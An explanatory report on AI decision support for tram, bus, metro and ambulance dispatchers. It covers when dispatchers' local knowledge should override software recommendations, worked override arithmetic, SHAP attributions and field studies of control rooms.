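# AI decision support for transport dispatchers and the local knowledge it lacks

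## What transport dispatchers decide and what the software gives them

Transport dispatchers work in control rooms or in the field, where they change services already running or assign vehicles to jobs. They work for tram, bus, rail and airline operators and for ambulance services, and some organisations call them controllers or supervisors. Dispatchers handle problems that the timetable doesn't plan for, such as a broken door, a driver who doesn't turn up or a street that the police have just closed.

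Dispatchers' screens increasingly also show a recommendation, a specific action that software proposes for the current situation, such as turning a late tram back two stops early. The software computes this action from the data it receives. The dispatcher has most of the same data, but also hears the radio, talks to colleagues and remembers last year's street festival. The central question is when a dispatcher's knowledge should change a recommended action, and whether the software helps or hinders that change.

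### Inside the control room

Briem, Buck and colleagues (2020), in *Incident Management in Public Transport*, interviewed five of the 35 dispatchers at the control room in Karlsruhe, a city in south-west Germany. At rush hour, four dispatchers are on duty for about 200 trams and 60 buses. One looks after the depot and one keeps passengers informed, so the two who handle running services have about 130 vehicles each. Bachmann, Briem and colleagues, in *Dynamics and Processes in Operations Control Centers in Urban Public Transport*, visited control rooms in Germany and Singapore and found between four and about 30 dispatchers coordinating 150 to 3,000 vehicles.

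Each vehicle reports its position, and a colour code marks it as early, on time, slightly late or very late. The screens show a line as a schematic diagram, and a ladder-shaped display shows where vehicles deviate from the schedule, according to *The modern digital control room*, an article in the trade magazine Intelligent Transport.

Dispatchers get much of their other information by voice. In the German control rooms, a driver who needs help can call the dispatcher with one of four signals. The assault signal takes priority over the others and opens a one-way channel, so the dispatcher has to work out from the noise in the vehicle whether to send an ambulance as well as the police. Drivers use the other three to report an accident, to report that a relief driver has not turned up, or to ask to talk about anything from a jammed door to feeling ill. If the driver cannot make sense of the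 scene, the dispatcher sends a transport warden, a mobile member of staff, to look and report back. Bachmann and colleagues saw several incidents in which measures came late or not at all because driver and dispatcher had misunderstood each other.

Dispatchers have little time to decide what to do. Control rooms keep manuals, but nobody opens them during an incident. *Analyse von Störungen und Dispositionen im ÖPNV* (Briem 2022) quotes a Karlsruhe dispatcher who says that they have to divert trams in the city centre rather than let them wait, because the whole network collapses once a blockage lasts more than five or ten minutes.

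*A framework for evaluating operations control on a metro line* (Carrel, Mishalani and colleagues, 2013) sorts the information that reaches a metro dispatcher into three streams. The control system shows the current state of the line, and the operating plan gives the state it should return to. Drivers, crew managers and field staff report what they can see from where they are. The first two streams arrive as data and the third mostly as speech, which accounts for much of the gap between what dispatchers know and what the software has to work with.

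### The main interventions and who pays for them

Dispatchers seldom shorten or divert trips. In Karlsruhe data from seven months of 2019 and 2020, Briem counted 170,053 trips, of which dispatchers shortened 1,571 (0.9%) and diverted 460 (0.27%). One closure in January 2020 led to 81 of the shortened trips within about seven hours.

A short turn ends a trip before its last stop and sends the vehicle back, usually to recover from a delay. It is also a common way to fix bunching. When a tram is late, more people are waiting at each stop, so boarding takes longer and the tram falls further behind. The tram after it has fewer people to pick up and runs early, until the two are travelling close together. Turning one of them back separates them. This helps passengers waiting in the opposite direction, because a vehicle reaches them roughly on time. It inconveniences passengers who have to get out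 and wait for the next tram, and those waiting at the stops the turned tram no longer reaches.

In the control rooms that Bachmann and colleagues observed, the dispatcher checks whether the vehicle behind a late one is catching up, then asks the driver how full the late vehicle is or reads the automatic passenger counter if there is one. A full vehicle carries on, while a nearly empty one may turn back early, but only if the delay would otherwise run into its next trip. Trams need a loop or a set of points to turn, and some branches offer passengers no other line. Dispatchers in Karlsruhe told Briem and colleagues that they do not turn every late tram on such branches, even where doing so would restore the timetable.

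Holding keeps a vehicle at a stop for a set time to even out the headways, a headway being the time between one vehicle and the next on the same line. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, give the simplest rule:

holding time = max((headway behind − headway ahead) / 2, 0)

If a bus is 4 minutes behind the one in front and 10 minutes ahead of the next, holding it for 3 minutes makes both gaps 7 minutes. Some people further along the line then catch a bus they would have missed, but others wait longer for it, and everyone on board is held for 3 minutes. The best place to hold a bus is therefore a stop where few people are on board and many are waiting further on. Briem reports this result from simulation research as early as 1980.

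A diversion takes a vehicle around a blockage and back onto its route. People at the skipped stops lose their service, while through passengers keep moving but have a different journey time. Karlsruhe dispatchers have vehicles leave the normal route as late as possible and rejoin it as early as possible. For one line they accept a longer detour because the direct one would miss two large interchange stops. Diversions also disrupt lines that the blockage didn't affect. One dispatcher told Briem that if five lines in each direction had to share a single-track section, the queue would stretch back through several districts.

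A cancellation removes a trip from the whole route, often because no driver is available. Passengers then face twice the usual gap between vehicles unless the dispatcher spreads out the remaining ones. Sometimes the dispatcher borrows a bus and its driver from a quieter line to keep a minimum service going, so that line's passengers also wait longer.

No agreed measure adds up these gains and losses. Punctuality measures how closely each vehicle keeps to the timetable, while regularity measures how even the intervals between vehicles are. If every tram on a ten-minute line runs exactly ten minutes late, the punctuality figures are very poor, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that passengers perceive only the first tram as delayed. Durand, Van Oort and Hoogendoorn (2018) estimate that rescheduling for regularity after incidents could save passengers in the Rotterdam area about €900,000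 a year in societal costs. They add that most operators plan and judge their services by punctuality, which makes it hard for dispatchers to work in any other way. Carrel and colleagues note that dispatchers are likely to form their own idea of good service where no official policy sets priorities. Software, however, can't produce a recommendation until somebody has chosen its measure of success.

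### Three kinds of software

A model's inputs, called features, are measured quantities such as a tram's delay or its distance to the end of the line. A fact that is not among the features can affect the output only by changing their values. A crowd on a platform, for example, may show up as a longer stop and then as a delay, but by then the driver has often told the dispatcher about it.

A classifier learns to sort cases into categories from examples with known answers. Here the examples are past traffic situations and the answers are what dispatchers did about them, so a good answer is the one a dispatcher would have given. The tram short-turn assistant in Karlsruhe works this way. Its training data contain vehicle positions, timetables and the measures that dispatchers triggered, according to *AI support for dispatchers*, by its supplier INIT. The method doesn't require a theory of good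 service and can pass the habits of experienced staff on to newcomers, including their mistakes. But agreement with past decisions is a misleading measure when interventions are so rare. On Briem's counts, a program that always answered "do nothing" would agree with the dispatchers on almost 99% of trips. Some of the variation in dispatchers' decisions also comes from factors missing from the classifier's input data. *Decision Factors in Service Control on High-Frequency Metro Line* (Carrel, Mishalani and colleagues, 2010) describes two similar disruptions that dispatchers handled differently, mainly because of crew considerations. Without crew data, the training data would contain two nearly identical cases with different labels.

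An optimiser works from rules instead of examples. Its designers specify a quantity to minimise, usually passenger delay, and constraints such as the capacity of a terminal, and the program searches the permitted plans for the one with the lowest total. The inputs are live vehicle positions and a set of assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In one series of metro models that Carrel and colleagues review, the designers treat passenger demand, running times and the length of the disruption as known in advance, but a dispatcher waiting for a tow truck does not know how long the disruption will last. Some later models do allow for uncertain demand and running times. The designers of the earlier series also compared their plans with doing nothing, so the savings they report do not show that an optimiser beats a working control room. *Big-Data-Enabled Multi-Agent Decision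 Support for Urban Public Transport Operation* (Trofimov and Komarov, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, in which staff can try out "what-if" interventions under realistic constraints and compare their effects on passengers and fleet readiness.

The last kind of software uses reinforcement learning: it learns a policy, a rule assigning an action to every situation, by trial and error in a simulator. In the bus holding tool that Rodriguez and colleagues tried in Chicago, the actions are holding times in steps of 30 seconds. The simulator draws running times from recorded data, moves individual passengers through the network, and computes a reward that credits saved waiting time and penalises added waiting and riding time. A good action is the one with the highest expected reward in the simulator. In live use the policy receives six numbers: the headway ahead, the predicted headway behind,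 the headway of the bus in front, the position along the route, the passenger load and the number of people boarding. Operators seldom have passenger counts in real time, so the tool estimates load and boardings from the observed headway and historical averages for the time of day. On the night of a big concert, it would therefore start from the load of an ordinary evening.

Learned models do not come with reasons, and developers often add a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for one model output. The method most discussed for this purpose is SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. It splits an output f(x) into a sum:

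f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output and φᵢ is the share of feature i. The method measures how much the expected output changes when the value of feature i becomes known, and averages this change over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a model gives a short turn a score of 0.70 against an average of 0.10. The shares might be +0.45 for the delay, +0.20 for the distance to the end of the line and −0.05 for everything else. The screen then highlights the factors with the largest shares. The average and the shares add up exactly to the score, even if the deciding fact that evening is a packed platform that no feature measures. A feature attribution explains the model's output but doesn't show whether turning the tram is a good idea.

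### What never reaches the model

A decision's local context consists of the facts about the place and moment that are relevant to it, such as a packed platform or a demonstration. A model can lack these facts, or the skill of using them, for different reasons that call for different remedies.

Some of the information dispatchers act on is never recorded as data. For example, a driver may say over the radio that the police expect to clear the junction in two minutes, and the dispatcher acts on it without leaving any record that software could read. INIT states that its model cannot use radio and telephone communication. Staff document incidents in a hurry, and INIT found that their entries may be poorly structured and mixed with personal data. More digital forms would help somewhat. Bachmann and colleagues suggest, for example, that after an accident call the on-board computer could prompt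 the driver for the number of injured people and offer a few answers to tap. But every such question takes the driver's attention at a bad moment, and designers can only include questions they have thought of beforehand.

Other facts are already stored digitally, but in another system. The Karlsruhe dispatchers gave Briem and colleagues a list of internal constraints that starts with legal limits on driving and rest time, and the data on drivers' shifts are in the staff management system. Maintenance is a similar constraint, because only one of the two Karlsruhe depots carries it out and a tram due for it has to finish the day there. A model that receives only positions and timetables may recommend a short turn that looks excellent but puts a driver over the legal limit. Connecting the systems would solve this problem, and engineers and contract negotiators could do that without special insight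 into how dispatchers think.

Staff also have skills they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise an acquaintance's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised it by. They rely on the details while attending to the whole. Briem and colleagues report something similar when they write that the Karlsruhe dispatchers take the limits of the track network into account "subconsciously". However, the location of points and loops is ordinary information that anyone can draw on a map. If anything here is tacit, it is the speed and judgement with which an experienced dispatcher weighs those limits against everything else. Knowledge can also be unwritten without being tacit. Carrel and colleagues mention that dispatchers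 often pass their methods on to new colleagues by word of mouth, so they can explain at least part of what they know. Interviews can recover that part, but for truly tacit skill the practical course is to keep the dispatcher involved in the decision.

Dispatchers are not always right when they disagree with the software. A 1992 study by Wilson and colleagues, summarised by Briem, found that dispatchers decided by observation, communication and intuition, and that some of their interventions increased the average waiting time. The main cause was that the dispatchers had too little information when they decided.

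## When staff know something the model does not

A dispatcher who knows about a street festival has good reason to question a recommendation that the software computed without that information. Whether passengers benefit when dispatchers act on such reasons is a separate question that arithmetic can largely answer.

### A short turn on an event day

The figures in this example are invented. A tram is running late, and turning it back early would save the passengers waiting in the opposite direction a total of 1,500 passenger-minutes. The 120 people still on board would each have to get out and wait six minutes for the next tram, which adds 720 passenger-minutes. The short turn would therefore save 780 passenger-minutes overall.

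On 5% of days, there is an event near the line and the next tram arrives almost full. It has room for only 20 of the 120 people, so the other 100 wait ten more minutes for the following tram. This adds 1,000 passenger-minutes of waiting, which turns the gain of 780 into a loss of 220.

The software has no data on events, so it has to treat both kinds of day alike. Its expected gain from the short turn is

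0.95 × 780 − 0.05 × 220 = 741 − 11 = 730

The software recommends the short turn every time. This is the best possible policy given its data, but it is wrong on every event day. More training data of the same kind would not help, because it would only make the figure of 730 more precise.

Now suppose that dispatchers can override the recommendation and let the tram run to the end of the line. Let h be the share of event days on which they override, and f the share of ordinary days on which they do so wrongly. Each correct override avoids a loss of 220 and each wrong one gives up a gain of 780, so the average effect per day is

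0.05 × h × 220 − 0.95 × f × 780 = 11h − 741f

Overriding the model helps only if f/h, the override rate on ordinary days divided by the override rate on event days, is below 11/741, or about 1.5%. In 1,000 days there are 50 event days and 950 ordinary ones. A dispatcher who catches all 50 events saves 11,000 passenger-minutes, but 15 needless overrides on ordinary days would cancel that saving. Even a dispatcher who never makes a mistake raises the average gain only from 730 to 741 passenger-minutes a day.

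The result is very different if the harm is severe. If the people who get out end up on a platform that is already dangerously crowded, the event-day loss might be 5,000 instead of 220. The expected gain of always turning the tram is still positive, at 741 − 250 = 491, so the recommendation stays the same. But the limit on f/h rises to 250/741, or about 34%, so a dispatcher who catches every event can now make 320 needless overrides in 1,000 days and still do better than always turning the tram.

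| | Event-day loss of 220 | Event-day loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain if the tram always turns | 730 | 491 |
| Average gain with perfect knowledge of events | 741 | 741 |
| Overriding helps if f/h is below | 1.5% | 34% |
| Overriding helps if the chance of an event is above | 78% | 13.5% |

The last row covers the same decision from the dispatcher's point of view. If q is the probability of an event given everything the dispatcher knows that evening, an override saves passengers time on average when q × 220 is greater than (1 − q) × 780, which is when q is above 78%. If the event-day loss is 5,000 instead of 220, the threshold falls to 13.5%. The rarity of events doesn't change these thresholds, but it makes a high q much harder to reach. Suppose a cue such as unusually heavy radio traffic occurs on 90% of event days and 10% of ordinary days. In 1,000 days it occurs on 45 event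 days and 95 ordinary days, so the chance of an event when the dispatcher notices it is only 32%. Overriding on every such cue would lose passengers 64,200 passenger-minutes over the 1,000 days if the event-day loss is 220, but save them 150,900 if it is 5,000.

A dispatcher needs only a reasonable suspicion to act against a severe harm, but must be almost certain to act against a mild and rare one, for example because the police have called to say that the square is full.

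The figure of 5,000 expresses the danger of a crush as an equivalent amount of waiting time, which somebody chose. An optimiser that minimises passenger delay does not account for that danger unless its designers assign it a value, and a dispatcher who refuses to send 120 people onto a packed platform may accept every fact the software uses but give the danger a different weight. The example also assumes that the only alternative to the short turn is to do nothing. A dispatcher who knows about the event may have a better idea, such as turning the tram one stop earlier where there is more space, and that override would be worth more than the 220 it avoids.

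### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overrides in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knows about this one should abandon the prediction. People now call such a fact a broken-leg cue.

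A broken leg is an unusually convenient cue. People are unlikely to imagine one that isn't there, and they don't need statistics to know how it affects a trip to the cinema. In the tram example's terms, f is close to zero and q is close to 100%. A closed junction is a similar cue, but a feeling that the evening will be busy is not, even though it may seem just as compelling at the time.

Meehl also concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula do so too often, and are wrong more often than right when they do. His scepticism rests on a long series of studies comparing experts with formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) collected 136 of them, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did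 better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted only if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

In most of these studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did. In one of the oldest, by Sarbin in 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students and were compared with an equation that used only school grades and one aptitude test. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page form on each student's background and a personal interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men, so extra information doesn't guarantee a better prediction. Grove and Meehl also found that experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula, which weakens the case for defending overrides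 by pointing to a dispatcher's 20 years in the control room.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. If 80% of a group reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular member has an 80% chance of reoffending. Dispatchers could make the same point about tonight's traffic. Grove and Meehl reply with a game of Russian roulette in which the player has to choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The player will only do this once, but it would be absurd to say that the odds don't matter. The reply works as long as the player knows nothing except the odds. A driver's report of a blocked junction gives a dispatcher further information, as looking into the chamber would give the player, but a mere feeling that tonight is different does not.

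These studies may apply only partly to a control room. They compare an expert's complete judgement with a formula, whereas a dispatcher accepts most recommendations and rejects a few. Grove and Meehl dismiss the idea of using both methods, because when a committee and an equation disagree about an applicant, only one can be followed. That is true, but it doesn't settle when to follow the committee. The extra information in the studies was also mostly more general material, such as interview notes and personality scores, and seldom included one fact that made the rest irrelevant.

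Company sales forecasting is a closer parallel, because planners start from the software's output and change it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, gathered more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software forecast demand for each product, and planners could then adjust the forecast for exceptional circumstances. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to optimism.

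An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes meetings at which marketing, sales and production staff went through the forecasts with promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. The three manufacturers changed 61%, 63% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. It's hard to believe that 92% of forecasts involved exceptional circumstances. In laboratory experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people adjust forecasts even when they have no additional information, partly because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment they carried on even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But when people have reliable information about a coming event, their adjustments usually help.

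Planners probably make large adjustments when they know something definite, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they merely feel that the number is a bit off. That would explain the difference between large and small adjustments, and the published results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, dispatchers should override a recommendation only when they can name the fact it leaves out. This matters more for short turns than for sales forecasts, because a tram either turns back early or does not, so every override is a large one, whatever the reason behind it. Dispatchers can make smaller changes to holding, such as cutting a recommended hold from 90 seconds to 60.

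Dispatchers may also be biased against short turns. Passengers who have to get off a tram complain to the driver on the spot, while those waiting in the other direction never find out that a short turn could have helped them. A dispatcher who hears only the complaints might let too many late trams continue to the end of the line.

### When two judgements are better than one

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out exactly when a person and an algorithm together are right more often than either alone. The person and the algorithm each answer a yes-or-no question, and somebody combines their answers into a final decision. Three digits record whether the person, the algorithm and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the person was right, the algorithm wrong and the final decision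 right.

To find out whether the final decisions beat the algorithm, add up the probabilities of the patterns in which the final decision is right and subtract those in which the algorithm is right. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110)

In the patterns 001 and 110, which are odd cases, the person and the algorithm agree but the final decision goes against both. If these never happen, the combination beats the algorithm exactly when Pr(101) is greater than Pr(010). Campagner and colleagues call this condition human correction. It means that when the person's judgement prevails over the algorithm's, the algorithm is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic correction means that when the person gives way, the person's own first judgement is wrong more often than right. The combination beats both the person and the algorithm if and only if both conditions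 hold.

This is much more demanding than the existence of broken-leg cases, which only requires that the person is sometimes right when the algorithm is wrong. An operator also cannot get the gain from a fixed rule about whether to trust the person or the algorithm. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy cannot, in general, do better than both. The person needs some way to tell, case by case, which of the two is likely to be right.

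In the invented tram example, human correction requires 0.05h to be greater than 0.95f, so f/h must be below 1/19, or about 5.3%. This limit differs from both limits in the table because accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, however large the loss. Dispatchers with a ratio of 3% would pass the test but still waste passengers' time if the event-day loss is 220. Dispatchers with a ratio of 10% would fail it, even though their overrides are well worth having if the loss is 5,000. An operator that judges overrides by the share that turned out to be right could therefore reward the wrong dispatchers.

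Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven datasets from medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The best result came from a small study of spinal X-rays, with 288 judgements, where the doctors were right 79% of the time, the AI 78%, and the final decisions 88%. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were no more accurate than the AI. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists alone were right in 76% of cases and the AI in 80%, but the final decisions were right in only 77%.

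The paper calls this the "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. But its counts for the four unsuccessful studies look more like Meehl's complaint about imaginary broken legs, where people override good advice because of exceptions that aren't real, than like too much deference to the algorithm. When the radiologists in the knee study were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 202 of 223 cases. But they also kept it in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the advice was right. In the other three unsuccessful studies, clinicians with a correct first answer also kept it against wrong advice about 85% of the time. In the successful study of colorectal endoscopy, they did so only 64% of the time, but they also gave up most of their own mistakes.

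Clinicians in these studies had little to go on beyond the scans and videos that the advice was about. A dispatcher may know a fact that isn't in the software's data, which should make the software's mistakes easier to spot. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person can combine their own judgment with a model's in a way that guarantees a better expected result if the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be too high when the other is too low. The person doesn't need to know exactly how good each source is. Negatively correlated errors are hard to achieve in a control room, because the dispatcher and the software both start from the same delay figure and will often both be misled by it.

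The software's advice is also less valuable when it draws on information the dispatcher already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the value of advice to an ideal user, who knows how much of it is new and weighs it accordingly. Advice can never make this user's decisions worse, but it is worth less the more it overlaps with what the user already knows, and less to an expert than to a beginner. So if access to a model makes decisions worse, the cause must be how people use it. One easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. For example, a dispatcher may see that a tram is 12 minutes late and lean towards turning it, and the software may then recommend a short turn, mostly because of that delay. The dispatcher has learned almost nothing new, even though the recommendation feels like a second opinion.

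### How SHAP divides a score

Highlighting the factors behind a recommendation can help with this problem. If the screen shows that a recommendation depends almost entirely on the delay, the dispatcher can see that the recommendation adds little to the delay figure on the other monitor. How much more the dispatcher can learn from the display depends on how SHAP calculates each factor's share.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

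φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when feature i is added to S. The formula is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

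With two features there are only two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. Take an invented short-turn classifier that receives a tram's delay and its load, meaning the number of people on board. The expected outputs for one particular tram are:

| What is known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 |
| Delay only | 0.30 |
| Load only | 0.01 |
| Delay and load | 0.20 |

The delay raises the expected output by 0.28 (from 0.02 to 0.30) if it comes first and by 0.19 (from 0.01 to 0.20) if it comes after the load, so its share is the average, +0.235. The load lowers the output by 0.01 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes after the delay, so its share is −0.055. Adding both shares to the starting value gives 0.02 + 0.235 − 0.055 = 0.20, the model's actual output.

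The load hardly matters on its own, but once the model has the delay, a well-filled tram counts strongly against a short turn. The load's share of −0.055 lies between these two effects and describes neither. A dispatcher who wants to know how much the load matters for this late tram would be better served by the second effect, −0.10.

Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only way of dividing a model's output among its features that has three properties. The shares add up to the output, a feature that is absent from the input gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument for SHAP over its rivals, but it has no bearing on whether the model has the right features.

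On an event day, the display therefore looks complete but leaves out the event. The event isn't one of the model's inputs, so it can't get a share of the score, and the same tram would get the same score and two bars whether there were 5,000 people in the square or none. Dispatchers could easily take the bars for a list of everything that matters, particularly if the screen labels the factors "reasons". The short-turn assistant in Karlsruhe uses this type of display.

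### Credit for the wrong feature

When a cause is missing from the data, the display can also attribute its effect to another factor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 past trips fell on event days. On those days, the police asked dispatchers to turn half the trams before the square, whether or not they were late. Dispatchers turned no other trams. Events slow traffic, so 40 of the 50 event-day trips ran late, compared with 95 of the other 950. Dispatchers therefore turned 25 trams, of which 20 were late and five were on time.

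A classifier given only lateness will learn that dispatchers turned 14.8% of late trams (20 of 135) and 2.5% of all trams, and it will use these rates as its scores. SHAP attributes the whole difference between a late tram's score and the average, +0.123, to lateness because it is the only feature. The screen would therefore give lateness as the reason for the short turn, but lateness didn't influence any of the decisions in the data. Dispatchers turned the trams because the police asked them to, and the events behind those requests also explain why so many of the turned trams were late.

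Adding the missing feature only partly solves the problem. With an event feature, the classifier scores 0.5 on event days and 0 on all others, whether or not the tram is late. For a late tram on an event day, the definition in Lundberg and Lee assigns +0.413 to the event and +0.062 to lateness. Lateness receives a share even though it no longer affects the score, because learning that a tram is late makes an event more likely and so raises the expected output.

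Software often uses a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee also describe, which treats the features as if they were independent. Lateness then gets zero and the event gets the full +0.475, which is the more sensible answer for this model. But the shortcut also evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur together, such as a tram standing empty in the depot with a delay of 15 minutes, where the output could be almost anything. Two programs that both show SHAP values can therefore highlight different factors for the same tram and the same model, and a dispatcher cannot tell from the screen which calculation produced the bars.

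Neither calculation establishes a cause. In the example without the event feature, the +0.123 correctly describes the classifier, which does respond to lateness. It does not show that dispatchers turned trams because they were late, or that getting the trams back on time would have made the short turns unnecessary. Finding out would require comparing what happened to similar trams in similar conditions with and without the delay.

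To judge whether the short turn is a good idea, a dispatcher needs estimates of what will happen to passengers if the tram turns and if it carries on. A classifier that imitates past decisions provides neither estimate. A display can therefore describe the model accurately, and the model can correctly predict what dispatchers usually do, even on an evening when the short turn leaves 100 people stranded.

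*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much explanations add to what people already know in a medical example, the decision whether to order a biopsy. It derives the human decisions by applying fixed rules to radiologists' written reports, so no doctor used the explanations. The model's features would have improved these decisions considerably, by about 0.12 on the paper's scale. The explanations alone offered little beyond what the decisions already reflected, while the decisions contained information that the explanations lacked. Only experiments can show how real people react to highlighted factors and how often they over-rely on them.

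Designers could also change which factors the system highlights. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) examines which features a system should show to a user who may have private information. It assumes a sophisticated user, who draws the right conclusions from the system's selection. For such a user, the selection that is best for somebody without private information also gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever else the user may know. Additional knowledge can't hurt an ideal user, so the worst case is to have none. This will reassure a designer who can't find out what dispatchers hear on the radio, but the selection may still show a well-informed dispatcher the wrong facts. A dispatcher who already knows about the event needs the number of free places on the next tram, which a display that ranks the delay and load of the late tram doesn't provide.

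## What observers of control rooms found that dispatchers know

Researchers have studied what dispatchers know by sitting beside them at work and interviewing them after their shifts. They found five kinds of knowledge: crowds and events, the state of a particular street or junction, the hours and abilities of crews, how far to trust a caller, and what colleagues are about to do. An operator could record some of this with little effort, but recording other parts would take up attention that dispatchers need for the incident.

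### The studies

Bachmann and colleagues visited six bus and tram control rooms in five cities in Germany and Singapore. In each, they interviewed a director or trainer about how staff are supposed to handle incidents. They then sat next to dispatchers for several hours during the morning or evening peak and asked questions when things were quiet. They also compared their notes with the manuals that some of the control rooms gave them. By watching the dispatchers, they learned reasons for decisions that were missing from both the interviews and the manuals.

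Briem and colleagues interviewed five Karlsruhe dispatchers, chosen by the shift leader, for about 30 to 70 minutes each. Three worked mainly in the control room and two were stand-ins. All five described the general procedure in much the same way. The three regulars, who had just finished a morning shift, described particular incidents in far more detail, while the stand-ins kept returning to the general procedure. A designer who spoke only to the stand-ins would probably conclude that the job follows rules more closely than it does.

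For *Diagnosis and Assessment of Operations Control Interventions* (2009), Carrel spent two weeks in January 2009 in the control room of the Central line, a London Underground line with up to 30 trains an hour in one direction through the city centre. Carrel watched the four to six people on each shift and discussed their decisions with them, along with past and hypothetical disruptions. Carrel then listed the factors that seemed to matter and asked the managers what they would change.

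Ambulance dispatch offers a close comparison. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, describe a desk in Cwmbran where a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator monitor every emergency call in Wales, nearly 2,000 a day. They send specialist teams, by helicopter or road, to about 15 incidents a day. A researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work, then 22 hours recording with pen and paper who spoke to whom and why.

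### Crowds and events

Dispatchers on the Central line did not try to manage everyday crowding, because the line was already running close to its capacity. But during a disruption, crowding restricted what they could do. They seldom held trains in stations ahead of a blockage at rush hour, since a held train fills up and then has no room for passengers further along the line. If they had to short-turn a train, they needed a station with enough platform space for everyone who would get off. Carrel also saw them consider how full the next train to the original destination was, which in the tram example decides whether the short turn does more good than harm.

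The London Underground calculated waiting times and excess travel times afterwards, but dispatchers could not see them while deciding. They relied on experience, and many had a strong "gut feeling" about which interventions would lead to complaints. This feeling varied between dispatchers.

These accounts cover crowding more than the concerts, matches and demonstrations that may cause it. Planned events would be the easiest of these things to record, since somebody only has to enter a date, a place and an expected attendance. Recording the load of the next vehicle requires passenger counters. A crowd that forms on a platform without warning is harder to record, because somebody has to notice and report it, or the operator has to install cameras and software that can estimate its size.

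### A particular street or junction

All the Karlsruhe dispatchers knew which stretches are most prone to disruption because trams share the road with cars there. The operator also requires each of them to drive a tram or bus for at least 20 hours a year, and most drive more. According to Briem and colleagues, this gives them the knowledge they need of the network and its limits. Once this knowledge is recorded on a map, most of it needs correcting only when the tracks change. Bachmann and colleagues found that control rooms differed less between Germany and Singapore than between road and rail, because tram dispatchers often have to short-turn trams where bus dispatchers can divert buses. A model therefore needs the local track layout more than examples from a similar city.

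During disruptions, dispatchers learn the current state of a junction from drivers, who report as each vehicle arrives. When something blocks a tram line for more than a few minutes, dispatchers often tell drivers to wait at the last set of points before the incident and call in, and then decide separately for each tram. During a diversion, drivers report at the last stop before the detour to check that it is still in force.

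Position data show that a tram has stopped, but not whether the van in front of it is about to move. Since drivers already report at fixed places, a button for "blocked" or "clear" would add little to their work and would give the software a time for each report. The expected length of the blockage is harder to capture, because it is a guess by someone at the scene and may change with every call.

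### Crew hours and abilities

Central line dispatchers told Carrel that their job was to run the service and that staffing the trains was up to the managers at the crew depots. But in the specific cases they discussed, the time and place of the next driver change often determined which train they picked for an intervention.

Carrel gives an idealised example. Four trains, here called A, B, C and D, are due to run eight minutes apart. After a blockage, A is 12 minutes late, B is eight minutes late, C is four minutes late and D is on time. All four are due to change drivers on the way back. The dispatcher moves A into B's place in the timetable, B into C's and C into D's. This leaves A's place empty, so the dispatcher turns D back early to fill it. A makes up its remaining four minutes of delay by reversing quickly at the terminus, and C waits four minutes because it is early for D's place.

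The dispatcher turned back the only one of the four trains that wasn't late, and all four now run on time in the other direction. The drivers of A, B and C finish eight minutes late and D's driver finishes 24 minutes early, but every relief driver can board an on-time train with the expected number.

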